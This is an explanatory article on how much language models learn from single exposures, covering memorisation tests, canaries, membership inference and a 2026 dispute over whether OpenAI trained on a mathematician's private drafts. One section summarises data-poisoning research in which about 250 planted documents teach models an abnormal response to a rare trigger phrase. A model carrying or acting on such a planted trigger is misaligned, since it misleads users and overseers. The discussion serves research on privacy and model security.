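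In the main experiments, the model saw each text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. When the researchers instead spaced the exposures 20 batches apart, the link between surprise and priming was clear after only three exposures. But the text still made up an eighth of each batch it appeared in, a far larger share than a chat would have in pretraining.

Priming reveals a secret only in a garbled form. If a chatbot began to give 212 kelvin as the critical temperature of other magnets, a stranger would get a false statement about those magnets and learn nothing about brelanite. A method can be more useful than a number in the wrong context, because a specialist who saw the mathematician's unusual technique in answers to other problems might realize where else it would work. Sun's results suggest that the number and the technique are the sort of material most likely to appear in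 unrelated answers, because both would be surprising in their original sentences.

### One example can mean millions of attempts

A model reported to have learned from "one example" may have seen that example more than once. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

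The software filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight solutions to each copy, or 1,024 attempts per step. By step 1,400, the model had attempted the problem about 1.4 million times.

The training mostly drew out abilities that the model already had. The model can't have learned much from the problem's content, because it could usually solve the problem before any training. The same was true of a second problem that also worked well on its own, which asked about wind pressure on a sail. The training set even gave a slightly wrong answer to that one, 12.8 instead of 12.7. For some problems, much of the improvement came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. In another test, the researchers rewarded only variety in the model's output, not correct answers, and the score still rose by 27 points.

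Reinforcement learning is a slow way to teach a model a new fact. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model can learn from every token in pretraining. In reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, however, the model may have to write thousands or millions of tokens to find out whether one answer is right. Singling out one number from a thousand takes about ten of these yes-or-no results.

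If a developer turned the chemist's chat into a reinforcement learning problem with 212 as its answer, the model would have to guess 212 before a reward could reinforce it. The training software might then reuse the problem thousands of times, so the chat could have much more influence than if it had occurred once in pretraining, even though she typed the number only once.

### Why 250 documents can change a model while more data weakens memory

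*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), seems to conflict with the finding that a larger training set weakens a model's memory of planted text. The researchers planted documents that taught models an abnormal response to a particular cue. A hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 or so documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

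Part of the explanation is that Souly and colleagues trained their larger models on more text. A larger model learns more from each exposure, which can offset the extra forgetting. *Hubble* kept model size fixed and used five times as much text. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary text fourfold for their two smallest models and found little difference.

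The rest probably comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose that a behaviour appears once a model has accumulated 10 units of learning, that each document adds 0.1, and that a larger training set removes half of the total. With 250 documents, the total falls from 25 to 12.5 and the behaviour still appears, so a test can give the same result for both training sets even though the memory is much weaker in one of them. With 100 documents, the total falls from 10 to 5 and the behaviour disappears, so the test shows the loss. This fits with *Hubble*, which found the clearest losses at low numbers of copies.

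The cue was also a phrase that rarely appears in ordinary text, so other training was unlikely to change the response to it. A fact about a book or a person is subject to more interference, because many other texts use similar words but continue differently.

In the poisoning experiments, when Souly and colleagues continued training a model on ordinary text alone, a planted behaviour slowly weakened. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to planted text changes with its size and how far training has progressed, so the figure of 250 documents is not a universal constant.

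The result is only weak evidence about a single disclosure. All 250 documents taught the same behaviour and so reinforced each other, which chats from 250 people with 250 different secrets would not do. Souly and colleagues also found that each planted document had less effect when many of them shared a batch, possibly because the effect depends on the number of separate updates. Thirty drafts scattered through a training run might therefore teach a model more than thirty copies in one batch.

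### The dispute over sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a learner learns from a given amount of data. People disagree about whether language models are sample-efficient, and both sides have solid evidence.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that language models are very bad at learning from little data. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as much. He rejects the explanation that evolution trained the human brain in advance, because the genome is far too small to store anything like a trained model's weights. He also argues that larger models would not close the gap, because under a well-known formula for how loss depends on model size and data, even an infinitely large model would still need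 about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss.

The other side argues that a trained model can learn something new quickly. GPT-2 recited strings that occurred in only one document, although they were repeated within it. Howard and Whitaker saw sudden drops in loss, which they took as a sign that models can remember an example after seeing it once. They suggested that developers might have to rethink how they train and use models.

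Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. Patel mostly writes about what it takes to build a capable model from nothing, or to add a skill such as preparing legal documents. A model that trains on the sentence about brelanite has already learned English grammar, units of temperature and a good deal of physics, so it only has to connect one name to one number. A model can therefore be a million times less efficient than a person at learning language and still retain something from a single sentence.

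More prior training does not seem to make a model learn facts faster, however. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a checkpoint with about nine times as much training as an earlier one gained no more from each new passage. The size of the gain from one exposure, and how fast it fades, are much better guides to the risk of a leak than the total amount of data a model needs.

### Isolating the influence of one document

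To find out what one document contributed to an answer, an investigator would ideally train the model twice, with and without it:

influence = log-probability of the answer with the document − log-probability without it

Two training runs can give somewhat different models even on identical data, because of random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the texts. Suppose the log-probability of "212" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the chemist's chat raises it by 0.05. An investigator would need 128 runs with the chat and 128 without it to make the difference twice its standard error, and nobody is going to train a commercial model that many times.

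Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by following a single run update by update and averaging over many passages. A jump right after the model trained on a set of passages is good evidence that those passages caused it. But an average over 40 passages measures the effect of a typical exposure, and the effect of any one passage could be much larger or smaller. Souly and colleagues trained each version of their models with three random seeds, which is enough to establish a large effect from hundreds of documents but far too few to establish a small effect from one.

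To avoid retraining the model, attribution methods typically use gradients to estimate whether training on a document would have pushed the weights towards a particular answer. This can help an investigator pick suspicious documents out of a large collection. It is weaker as proof, because the chemist's chat and a published paper on similar magnets may push the weights in a similar direction. An investigator also needs the training data and the weights, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

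### Long technical arguments

All of these experiments used material much simpler than a research paper. Calderon and colleagues asked for single facts, and Wu and colleagues used pairs of names. Chang and colleagues' combination probes came closest to testing an argument, but they required only a few sentences from one passage. The drafts that mathematicians have complained about contain long chains of steps, each depending on earlier ones.

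The models were also small. The largest in the experiments with planted text had 13 billion parameters, while Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion. As with verbatim recall, the results so far do not show the net effect of increasing both model size and training set size.

A model may learn less from a proof than from a simple fact, because a proof contains hundreds of connected details, and Chang and colleagues' models learned less from each exposure about combining facts than about anything else tested. If a model retained only scattered fragments, it could not reconstruct the argument by recall alone.

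But a competitor may need only the key step, since a capable model can fill in the rest. Even a small effect could then matter, because a model can try a problem many times and use software to check the results. Suppose the model finds the key step in one attempt out of 10,000, and exposure to the draft doubles this rate to one in 5,000. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of finding the step at least once rises from about 10% to 18%. The model might well have found the proof without seeing the draft, and a successful attempt would look the same either way.

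A direct test would plant new proofs once each in the training data of a leading model, keep similar proofs out, and compare how often the model solves the two sets of problems. Only the companies that train such models could run this test, and none appears to have published one.

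## Testing whether a model has learned a particular text

A developer can test for learning far more thoroughly than an outsider. Searching for a text and planting a canary require access to the training data. Matched comparisons and most forms of membership inference require the probabilities a model gives to each token. Anyone with enough computing power can calculate these for an open model, but an ordinary chatbot user sees only the answers.

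### Searching the training data

When the training data is available, the first step is to search it for the text, since a model can't have memorised a text that was never there. Nik Khah used a public index called infini-gram, which takes about thirty milliseconds to count how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs in the training data of two families of open models.

This count is a minimum because exact matching misses any copy with a different quotation mark or line break. Paragraphs of 140 words from well-known novels typically had no exact match, even though both datasets contained many copies of the novels. An engineer looking for the chemist's chat should therefore search for "brelanite" rather than her whole message.

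A search can find no matches because the text isn't in the data or because the search is broken. To check for broken searches, Nik Khah began every batch with a sentence that was certainly in the data, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and rejected the batch if that sentence had no matches.

### Planting a canary

A match in the training data shows that the model had a chance to learn a text, but not that it did. To find out how much a training run memorises, a developer can plant canaries, which are unique made-up texts, and test the finished model for them. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set out the method, which needs both the training data and the model's probabilities:

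1. Choose a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is", followed by nine digits.
2. Fill the blank at random, so that the model has no way to work out the answer.
3. Add the sentence to the training data. Plant some canaries once and others many times.
4. Train the model exactly as for the real product.
5. Calculate the probability of the sentence with every possible code, and rank the codes from most to least probable.

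The exposure score converts the planted code's rank into a measure of how much the model would help someone guess it:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

A nine-digit code has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted code ranks 1,000th, log₂ of its rank is about 10.0, so its exposure is the difference, 19.9. Someone who tried the codes in the model's order would reach the right one on the 1,000th try, while random guessing would take about 500 million tries on average. A code that ranks first has the maximum exposure, 29.9. Half of all codes that the model has never seen have an exposure below 1.

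Ranking a billion codes takes a long time, so a tester may compare the planted code with a random sample instead. If 1% of the sampled codes are at least as probable, the exposure is about log₂(100), or 6.6. Sampling works badly for a code that ranks 1,000th, because only one code in a million is at least as probable. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain no such code, and the tester could conclude only that the exposure was above about 12.

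A high exposure score does not mean that the model will write the code. In one of Carlini and colleagues' examples, the planted code ranked first out of a billion and began with a 2, but the model's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong.

Their results come from older and much smaller networks, but they fit the later evidence on dilution. Google's Smart Compose, which suggested sentence endings in emails, was trained on billions of word sequences. It showed no sign of memorising the rarest canaries, and even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. A translation model trained on just 100,000 examples made a canary planted once about 1,000 times as likely as chance.

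### How the design of a canary changes the result

A canary has to be unusual enough that the model can't predict it without having seen it, but not so strange that the model can't learn it. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generated canaries using a language model with its temperature raised, a setting that makes it pick improbable tokens more often. The resulting text was odd but mostly readable. They planted 3,000 of these canaries while fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 on emails, and held back another 3,000 as controls.

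To test recall, they gave the fine-tuned model 50 tokens of a canary and had it write the next ten. They counted the completions that were correct or nearly correct, then subtracted the count for the held-back canaries. The canaries that gave the strongest results were less random in this test than in the recognition test, and the most effective level of randomness rose with the number of weights that fine-tuning could change. A developer who tries only one kind of canary may therefore underestimate what a model can memorise.

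The position of the secret in a training example can matter even more. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open 20-billion-parameter model to sort bank customers' questions. Each canary had a made-up customer and a four-digit code, and the training response always included the code. The customer's message also included the code in one version, but in the other the researchers had blacked it out.

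When the model could see the code in the message during training, it learned to copy it from there. If the researchers put a different code in the message, the model copied that one every time. When they tested the model without the code in the message, median exposure was below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When the message hid the code during training, the model had to connect the code with the customer, and median exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 by 16 appearances.

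If the chemist types 212 kelvin and the chatbot repeats it, her chat resembles the version with a visible code, so instruction tuning on that reply may mostly teach the model to copy a number from a request. She would be less protected if the developer trained the model on every token, including her message, or on the reply without her message.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that canaries affect each other's scores. In a model that reads screenshots, canaries that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.1, or a rank of about 1,160 among 20,000 candidate codes. When the researchers added other canaries that appeared eight or 16 times, the median for those that appeared once rose to 7.0, or a rank of about 160. *Hubble* found little interference between different kinds of planted text in pretraining, so the effect may be stronger in fine-tuning or between canaries with the same format.

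A canary's score depends on when it appears in training and how the learning rate changes. With a constant rate, canaries that appeared eight times near the start of the banking run had a median exposure of 3.7, while those that appeared eight times near the end had 13.3. When the rate fell during training, the early canaries scored 8.8 and the late ones 1.3. A low score for one set of canaries is therefore weak evidence that a real secret seen at another point in training would be safe.

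### Comparing a text with matched controls

The exposure metric works for random codes because every code is equally likely to be the planted one. Ordinary text has no such set of equally likely alternatives. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, faced the same problem with models that predict where people will go next. A model will rate a real commute above a random series of places even if it has never seen that commute, because the random series makes no sense as a journey. They therefore compared each person's movements with those of people who had similar habits.

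Cooper and colleagues apply the same idea to text. Their test needs the model's probabilities, but the tester does not have to control the training:

1. Fix the prompt, the way of choosing tokens and the scoring rule in advance. The score is usually the probability the model gives to the end of a passage after reading its beginning.
2. Collect controls that match the passage in source, format and length. Neither the controls nor near-duplicates of them may be in the training data.
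3. Score the passage and all the controls in the same way.
4. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of controls. A passage the model had never seen would in effect be one more control, equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose a tester has 999 controls and four of them score at least as high as the passage. The p-value is (1 + 4) / 1,000 = 0.005, so an unseen passage would do this well only about one time in 200. If no control scores as high, the p-value is 0.001, the lowest that 999 controls can give. Reaching 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 controls.

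The p-value applies to one passage at a time. Someone who tests 1,000 unseen passages and counts any p-value up to 0.01 as evidence of learning should expect about ten false positives.

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 control passages from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding to generate the continuation. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, so about a quarter of the apparent recall could have been ordinary prediction.

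Longer endings gave much clearer evidence. The model completed 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the seen passages and 0.04% of the unseen ones. The 0.04% came from a single control, whose text turned out to have been in the training data. All the controls were newer than the seen passages, so a difference in subject or style could explain part of the gap for short endings.

Exact completion is a crude measure, since a model that gets 49 of 50 tokens right fails the test. The researchers then used the probability of the whole ending as the score, and allowed about one false alarm per 1,000 unseen passages. After excluding the expected false alarms, they found evidence of memorisation for 2.64% of the 50-token endings and 1.06% of the ten-token ones.

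They also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. They paired each of four books in its training data with a later book by the same author, and scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both. They used the highest score in the later book as the threshold for the earlier one. Before setting the threshold, they removed quotations from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel, because the model had probably trained on them.

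The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of a less famous thriller, *Killer Instinct*. These percentages have no false-alarm rate because each is based on one control book rather than a random sample. They also provide little evidence about single exposures, since famous novels are widely quoted on the web.

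### How many attempts an extraction takes

Even a probability as small as 10⁻²⁷ can be evidence that a model has memorized a passage. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.29, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷. A probability of 0.29 for every token is high for a novel, because the model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. If the model does not predict any passage in the matching unseen book this well, memory is a better explanation than luck.

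Whether the passage would ever appear in an answer is a separate matter. If an output has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, state the same rule for any chosen chance of success. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the rule becomes very simple:

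attempts needed ≈ 3 / p

| Probability of the output | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 1,000 attempts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | Less than a second |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 35 days |
| 10⁻²¹ | About 3 × 10²¹ | 95 billion years |
| 10⁻²⁷ | About 3 × 10²⁷ | A million times longer |

For this reason, Cooper and colleagues call a text extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, they could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, although the model had memorised 68.5%.

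The same arithmetic shows how much a failed test rules out. If the chemist asks a chatbot about brelanite 300 times and never gets 212 kelvin, the probability of that answer to that question is probably below 1%. This estimate requires randomly sampled answers, because greedy decoding would give her essentially the same answer every time. But if the probability were one in 10,000 and 100,000 strangers each asked the question once, about ten of them would get the number. Her 300 attempts also don't test other ways of asking.

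### Membership inference and its weak tests

The simplest membership inference test calculates a model's average loss on a text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is low. This mostly identifies text that is easy to predict. A cliché has a low loss in any good model, whether or not the model was trained on that copy of it.

*Hubble*'s four standard tests, which barely beat guessing on passages planted once, faced the same difficulty. A better test subtracts the result from a reference model that has not trained on the text:

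score = log-probability in the tested model − log-probability in the reference model

Suppose a cliché has a log-probability of −10 in both models, while the chemist's sentence has one of −27 in the tested model and −28 in the reference. The loss test would pick the cliché, but subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the tested model's gives a score of 0 for the cliché and 1 for her sentence. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) also describes tests that have the model complete a text several times and measure how many short phrases match the original.

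A badly chosen set of controls can make a weak test look strong. Nik Khah tested a model on twelve famous lines, using the same scale as *Hubble*, where guessing scores 0.5. With the same model and famous lines, the loss test scored 0.83 when the controls were the same kind of lines with a word changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written prose.

Even a test that compares a sentence with a copy differing by one word can mislead. Nik Khah replaced single words in sentences from novels with close synonyms, such as "cottage" for "house". The model gave the original a higher probability in more than 90% of pairs, but the margin was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times in the training data. The margin was therefore due to the novelist's choice of words rather than the model's memory of the sentence.

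Researchers have often used newer texts as controls because an older model can't have been trained on them. But newer texts also differ in topic and style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple programs that never used the model have outperformed published tests on such collections.

### What the strongest tests can detect after one exposure

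Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the kind of better test that researchers usually avoid because it takes too much compute. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. For each text, they could then check whether the tested model more closely resembled the reference models that had trained on it or those that had not.

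With one pass over a training set of typical size, the test's best score was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. Its score for the billion-parameter model was 0.553. In a separate experiment, the test scored 0.744 for a small model trained with two passes over half the data, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it.

The researchers then took the 1,000 texts that the test had rated most likely to be training data for a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The researchers could not realistically extract any of the 713, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Texts that were easy to detect were therefore still unlikely to leak.

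Banaei and colleagues used a more realistic training run and an almost ideal reference model. They repeated the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, which covered 50 billion tokens, with new documents inserted. They matched candidate documents in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which one of each pair to insert. The reference was a version the model's developers had already published, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

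In 4,832 of the pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and occurred once. On average, its log-probability per token rose by 0.022 more than its partner's. Over a 1,000-token document, that adds up to 22, or a factor of about four billion in probability. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

This is very strong evidence that one exposure has an effect, but the test rarely identified individual inserted documents. The difference between partners varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.031 per token, so many unseen documents gained more than many inserted ones. The test scored 0.767 overall. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it detected only 3.8% of inserted ones. An improved version that adjusted for how much the score varied from token to token detected 8.8%. Tests without a reference model scored at most 0.566.

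A tester who searches a large collection will get even less reliable results. If one document in 500 was in the training data, the 3.8% test would be wrong about more than 99% of the documents it flagged, because the 1% of unseen documents it wrongly flags would far outnumber the inserted documents it catches.

With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Detection rose with repetition. In a similar analysis, the test detected 6% of papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the samples at the higher counts were small.

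Testing a whole collection works much better than testing a single document, because the random differences between documents average out. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needed 87 pairs when the researchers used a weaker reference, the checkpoint from before the final stage. The controls have to come from the same field as the documents being tested. Training on the inserted papers made other scientific papers more probable too, so when the researchers compared sets of 13 unseen papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

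About 89% of the average effect remained after later training turned the model into a chatbot, although the documents that showed it most clearly were often not the same ones as before.

Fine-tuned models are easier to test, partly because they can be compared with the model from before fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) focuses on the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Training usually raises the probability of the right token at these positions, even when another token remains more probable. In the chemist's sentence, this increase is most likely to appear at "212".

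### Errors that produce false results

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The prompt contains the answer | The model reproduces unseen controls just as often |
| The text is guessable | Unseen texts of the same kind and length also succeed, or a model from before the text existed can write it |
| The training data contains a near-duplicate | A search for shorter phrases finds a quotation, another edition or a later draft |
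| The model searches the web or reads saved notes | The answer disappears when the tester turns off search, memory and connected files |
| The tester treats a failed extraction as proof of absence | The same test also fails on texts that are certainly in the training data |

Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages from its prompt. It succeeded with 70.1% of the passages it had trained on and 70.6% of those it had not.

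A prompt can also supply the answer less obviously. One published method uses a program to search for a prompt that makes a model write a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt has fewer tokens than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used a slightly relaxed version to make Llama 2 13B produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place years after the model was trained. The successful prompt was one token shorter than the remark and contained several of its words.

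Near-duplicates can cause both false positives and false negatives. If another copy of a text is in the training data, a successful test does not show which copy the model learned from. If a control has a copy in the training data, it scores too high, which can hide real memorisation. Nik Khah slightly changed twelve famous lines to produce sentences that no model should have seen, but found that people had already written two of them.

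Web search creates a different problem, because the model may be reading the answer online rather than remembering it. A link to a source shows that it searched, but it may have searched even if the answer has no link. The tester should turn search off, or use an API without it, and use an account that has never contained the text.

### What an ordinary user can establish

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, point out that most tests need numbers that a closed model's provider usually doesn't share. Their alternative uses only the tokens the model writes, and measures how close in meaning they are to the tokens in the real text. It still assumes that a model predicts its training text better than other text, so a text that is easy to predict could mislead it much as it misleads a loss test.

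A user can still run a small matched comparison. The chemist could ask a chatbot what temperature brelanite loses its magnetism at, without mentioning 212, and ask the same question about 19 invented materials with similar names. She would start a new chat for each question and ask about every material equally often. If the chatbot answers "212 kelvin" more often for brelanite than for any of the others, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With 99 invented names, it would be 0.01. If the chatbot gives 212 for many of the names, it probably tends to give that number whatever the material.

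A positive result would show that the model connects brelanite with 212 kelvin, but not that the connection came from her chat, since a colleague may have put the number in a public talk or another chat. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word in a clean session, that is stronger evidence that it trained on some copy of the passage, but it doesn't show which copy.

Failed attempts can't show that the model learned nothing, no matter how many there are. The user can't see whether the probability of "212" rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and may not know whether the provider changed the model halfway through the test. Asking the chatbot whether it trained on a text isn't a reliable test either, because it has no record of its training data.

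Users can also plant their own canaries. If someone includes a random nine-digit code in a chat and a model later produces it in a clean session, that is very good evidence that the model was trained on the chat, because a single guess has a one in a billion chance of being right. But a model would almost certainly not reproduce a code that occurred only once in pretraining, so not seeing the code is very little evidence that the chat wasn't used.

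Someone who types half of a confidential draft into a chatbot to see whether it can finish the text gives the provider another copy of that half. If the account's settings allow training, that copy may end up in a later model's training data.

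## Judging a claim that a model learned from someone's private chats

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced three discoveries that resembled unpublished work by outside researchers. In all three cases, the researchers had discussed their work with the company's models and wondered whether the models had learned from those chats. Outsiders can't search the companies' training data, so they have to judge such a claim from dates, settings and the content of the results.

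The claim is both that the company trained a model on the chats and that this training affected the result. A company could train a model on a mathematician's drafts, and the model could still produce a proof that didn't depend on them.

An investigator can work through a claim in this order:

1. Fix the dates. Find out when the person first typed each important idea, when the company last added data to the model, and when the suspicious result appeared.
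2. Establish whether the chats could have entered training, given the product, the settings and any clicks on feedback buttons.
3. Count how many chats and drafts contain the idea.
4. Compare the two pieces of work in detail, looking for features that appear in the private chats but in no public source.
5. List the other ways the company could have reached the same result.
6. Ask which record would decide the matter, and who holds it.

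If the person shared the idea too late for it to be in the training data, or the company kept the chats out of all training, the model didn't learn the idea from those chats, and the resemblance must have another cause.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" if a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Whether this ever happens was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The official problem statement has four versions, two of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Mathematicians often try their ideas first on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction.

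Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on blowups for about a year as a personal project. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. The dates below come from the two sides' own accounts. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) collects many of these accounts in chronological order.

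| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their main results, including a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| August 22 | They verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets its agents to work |
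| September 5 | The agents find a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force |
| September 6 | Buckmaster and OpenAI talk |
| September 7–8 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, and OpenAI follows about 12 hours later |

On September 6, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions or given it access to them. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. In his public statement, he wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used."

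OpenAI responded in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

The denial covers people reading the drafts and agents having them in their context. It doesn't cover whether the drafts influenced the model's weights, which is why OpenAI needed the second sentence. Both sentences can be true at once, and Buckmaster can't tell from either whether OpenAI trained on his sessions.

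### Could the drafts have entered training?

The dates are consistent with the model having learned from the pair's chats. OpenAI began training it on August 28, 13 days after the pair had their main results, and switched its agents to a further trained version while they were working. The start date is not an admission that OpenAI used data from after Buckmaster's discovery, as he took it to be, because developers can assemble training data long before a run starts, and OpenAI gave no date for the newest text in this model's data.

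The pair's ideas also date from different times. Their general plan, to take a published method and make it work with a smooth force, was presumably in their drafts for months. Their Euler proof did not exist before the middle of August, so it could have helped only if OpenAI selected it, processed it and trained on it within three weeks. A late stage of training could happen that quickly, but the older drafts were much more likely to be included.

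The type of account also matters, because OpenAI trains on data from personal accounts by default but not on data from business accounts or its API. Buckmaster paid for his tools from his research funds, which could have covered any of these options. In their public accounts of September 8, neither he nor OpenAI said whether the pair had turned training off. Five days later, Popular AI (2026) reported in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that no evidence proved the model had been trained on the private work.

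If both men had opted out on every account from the beginning and never clicked a feedback button, OpenAI could have trained on the drafts only by breaking its own rules. Otherwise, the drafts may have given the model many exposures to the same ideas, since each new version would restate them in slightly different words.

### Comparing the proofs

Both teams built on work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the pair construct an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combine them into one flow that blows up. But infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one, much as adding endlessly finer ripples can make a smooth curve jagged. By 2023, the two had proved a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with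 a rough force, and the remaining problem was to keep the combined force smooth.

A resemblance in the general method is therefore very weak evidence of training on private drafts. The method was in published papers, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have had those papers in their context. A model can use a text in its context far more reliably than one it saw in training. The important comparison is how each proof keeps the force smooth, because the published work lacked that part.

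People who have compared the proofs disagree about how similar they are. OpenAI wrote that they "differ significantly". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same on X, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. These descriptions may be compatible if one is about the broad strategy and the other is about the details.

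After he started reading OpenAI's proof, Alpöge added that it looked more like an unpublished proof he and Buckmaster had than like the Euler proof they had just published. A close match with an unpublished proof is harder to explain from public sources. However, this was a first impression, posted the same evening by an employee of OpenAI's main competitor, and the unpublished proof may also share its main features with the Madrid papers.

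Arbitrary details would be much better evidence than shared mathematics, because two mathematicians may well find the same lemma independently. Alpöge mentioned that he and Buckmaster made puns, such as "smooth criminale", on the name of the other proof's ansatz (the assumed form of the solution). If that pun appeared in the messages between OpenAI's agents, coincidence would be very hard to believe. The same would be true of a copied mistake or a matching constant that could have had any value.

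### The competing explanations

The rumour best explains why OpenAI solved the problem three weeks after the pair's breakthrough. OpenAI started work after hearing that somebody had succeeded, and a company that believes a problem is solvable has a better reason to spend millions of dollars on it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents searching and find it.

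It is less clear whether the rumour also gave away the method. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to trace it and heard that in the original version Claude had proved the Navier–Stokes and Hodge conjectures true. Anyone who took this to mean that flows always stay smooth would have searched in the wrong direction. But the economist Kevin Bryan wrote that OpenAI pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". If he is right, people passed on part of the idea and no model had to learn it from a chat. OpenAI says it did not see the pair's work "through any means", but that does not rule out having heard about a strategy.

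Buckmaster was suspicious partly because OpenAI had chosen the version of the problem with a force, which he and Alpöge had quietly chosen themselves. OpenAI's account weakens this argument. The company says it split all four versions of the problem among different groups of agents, so some of them would have worked on a version with a force without any hint.

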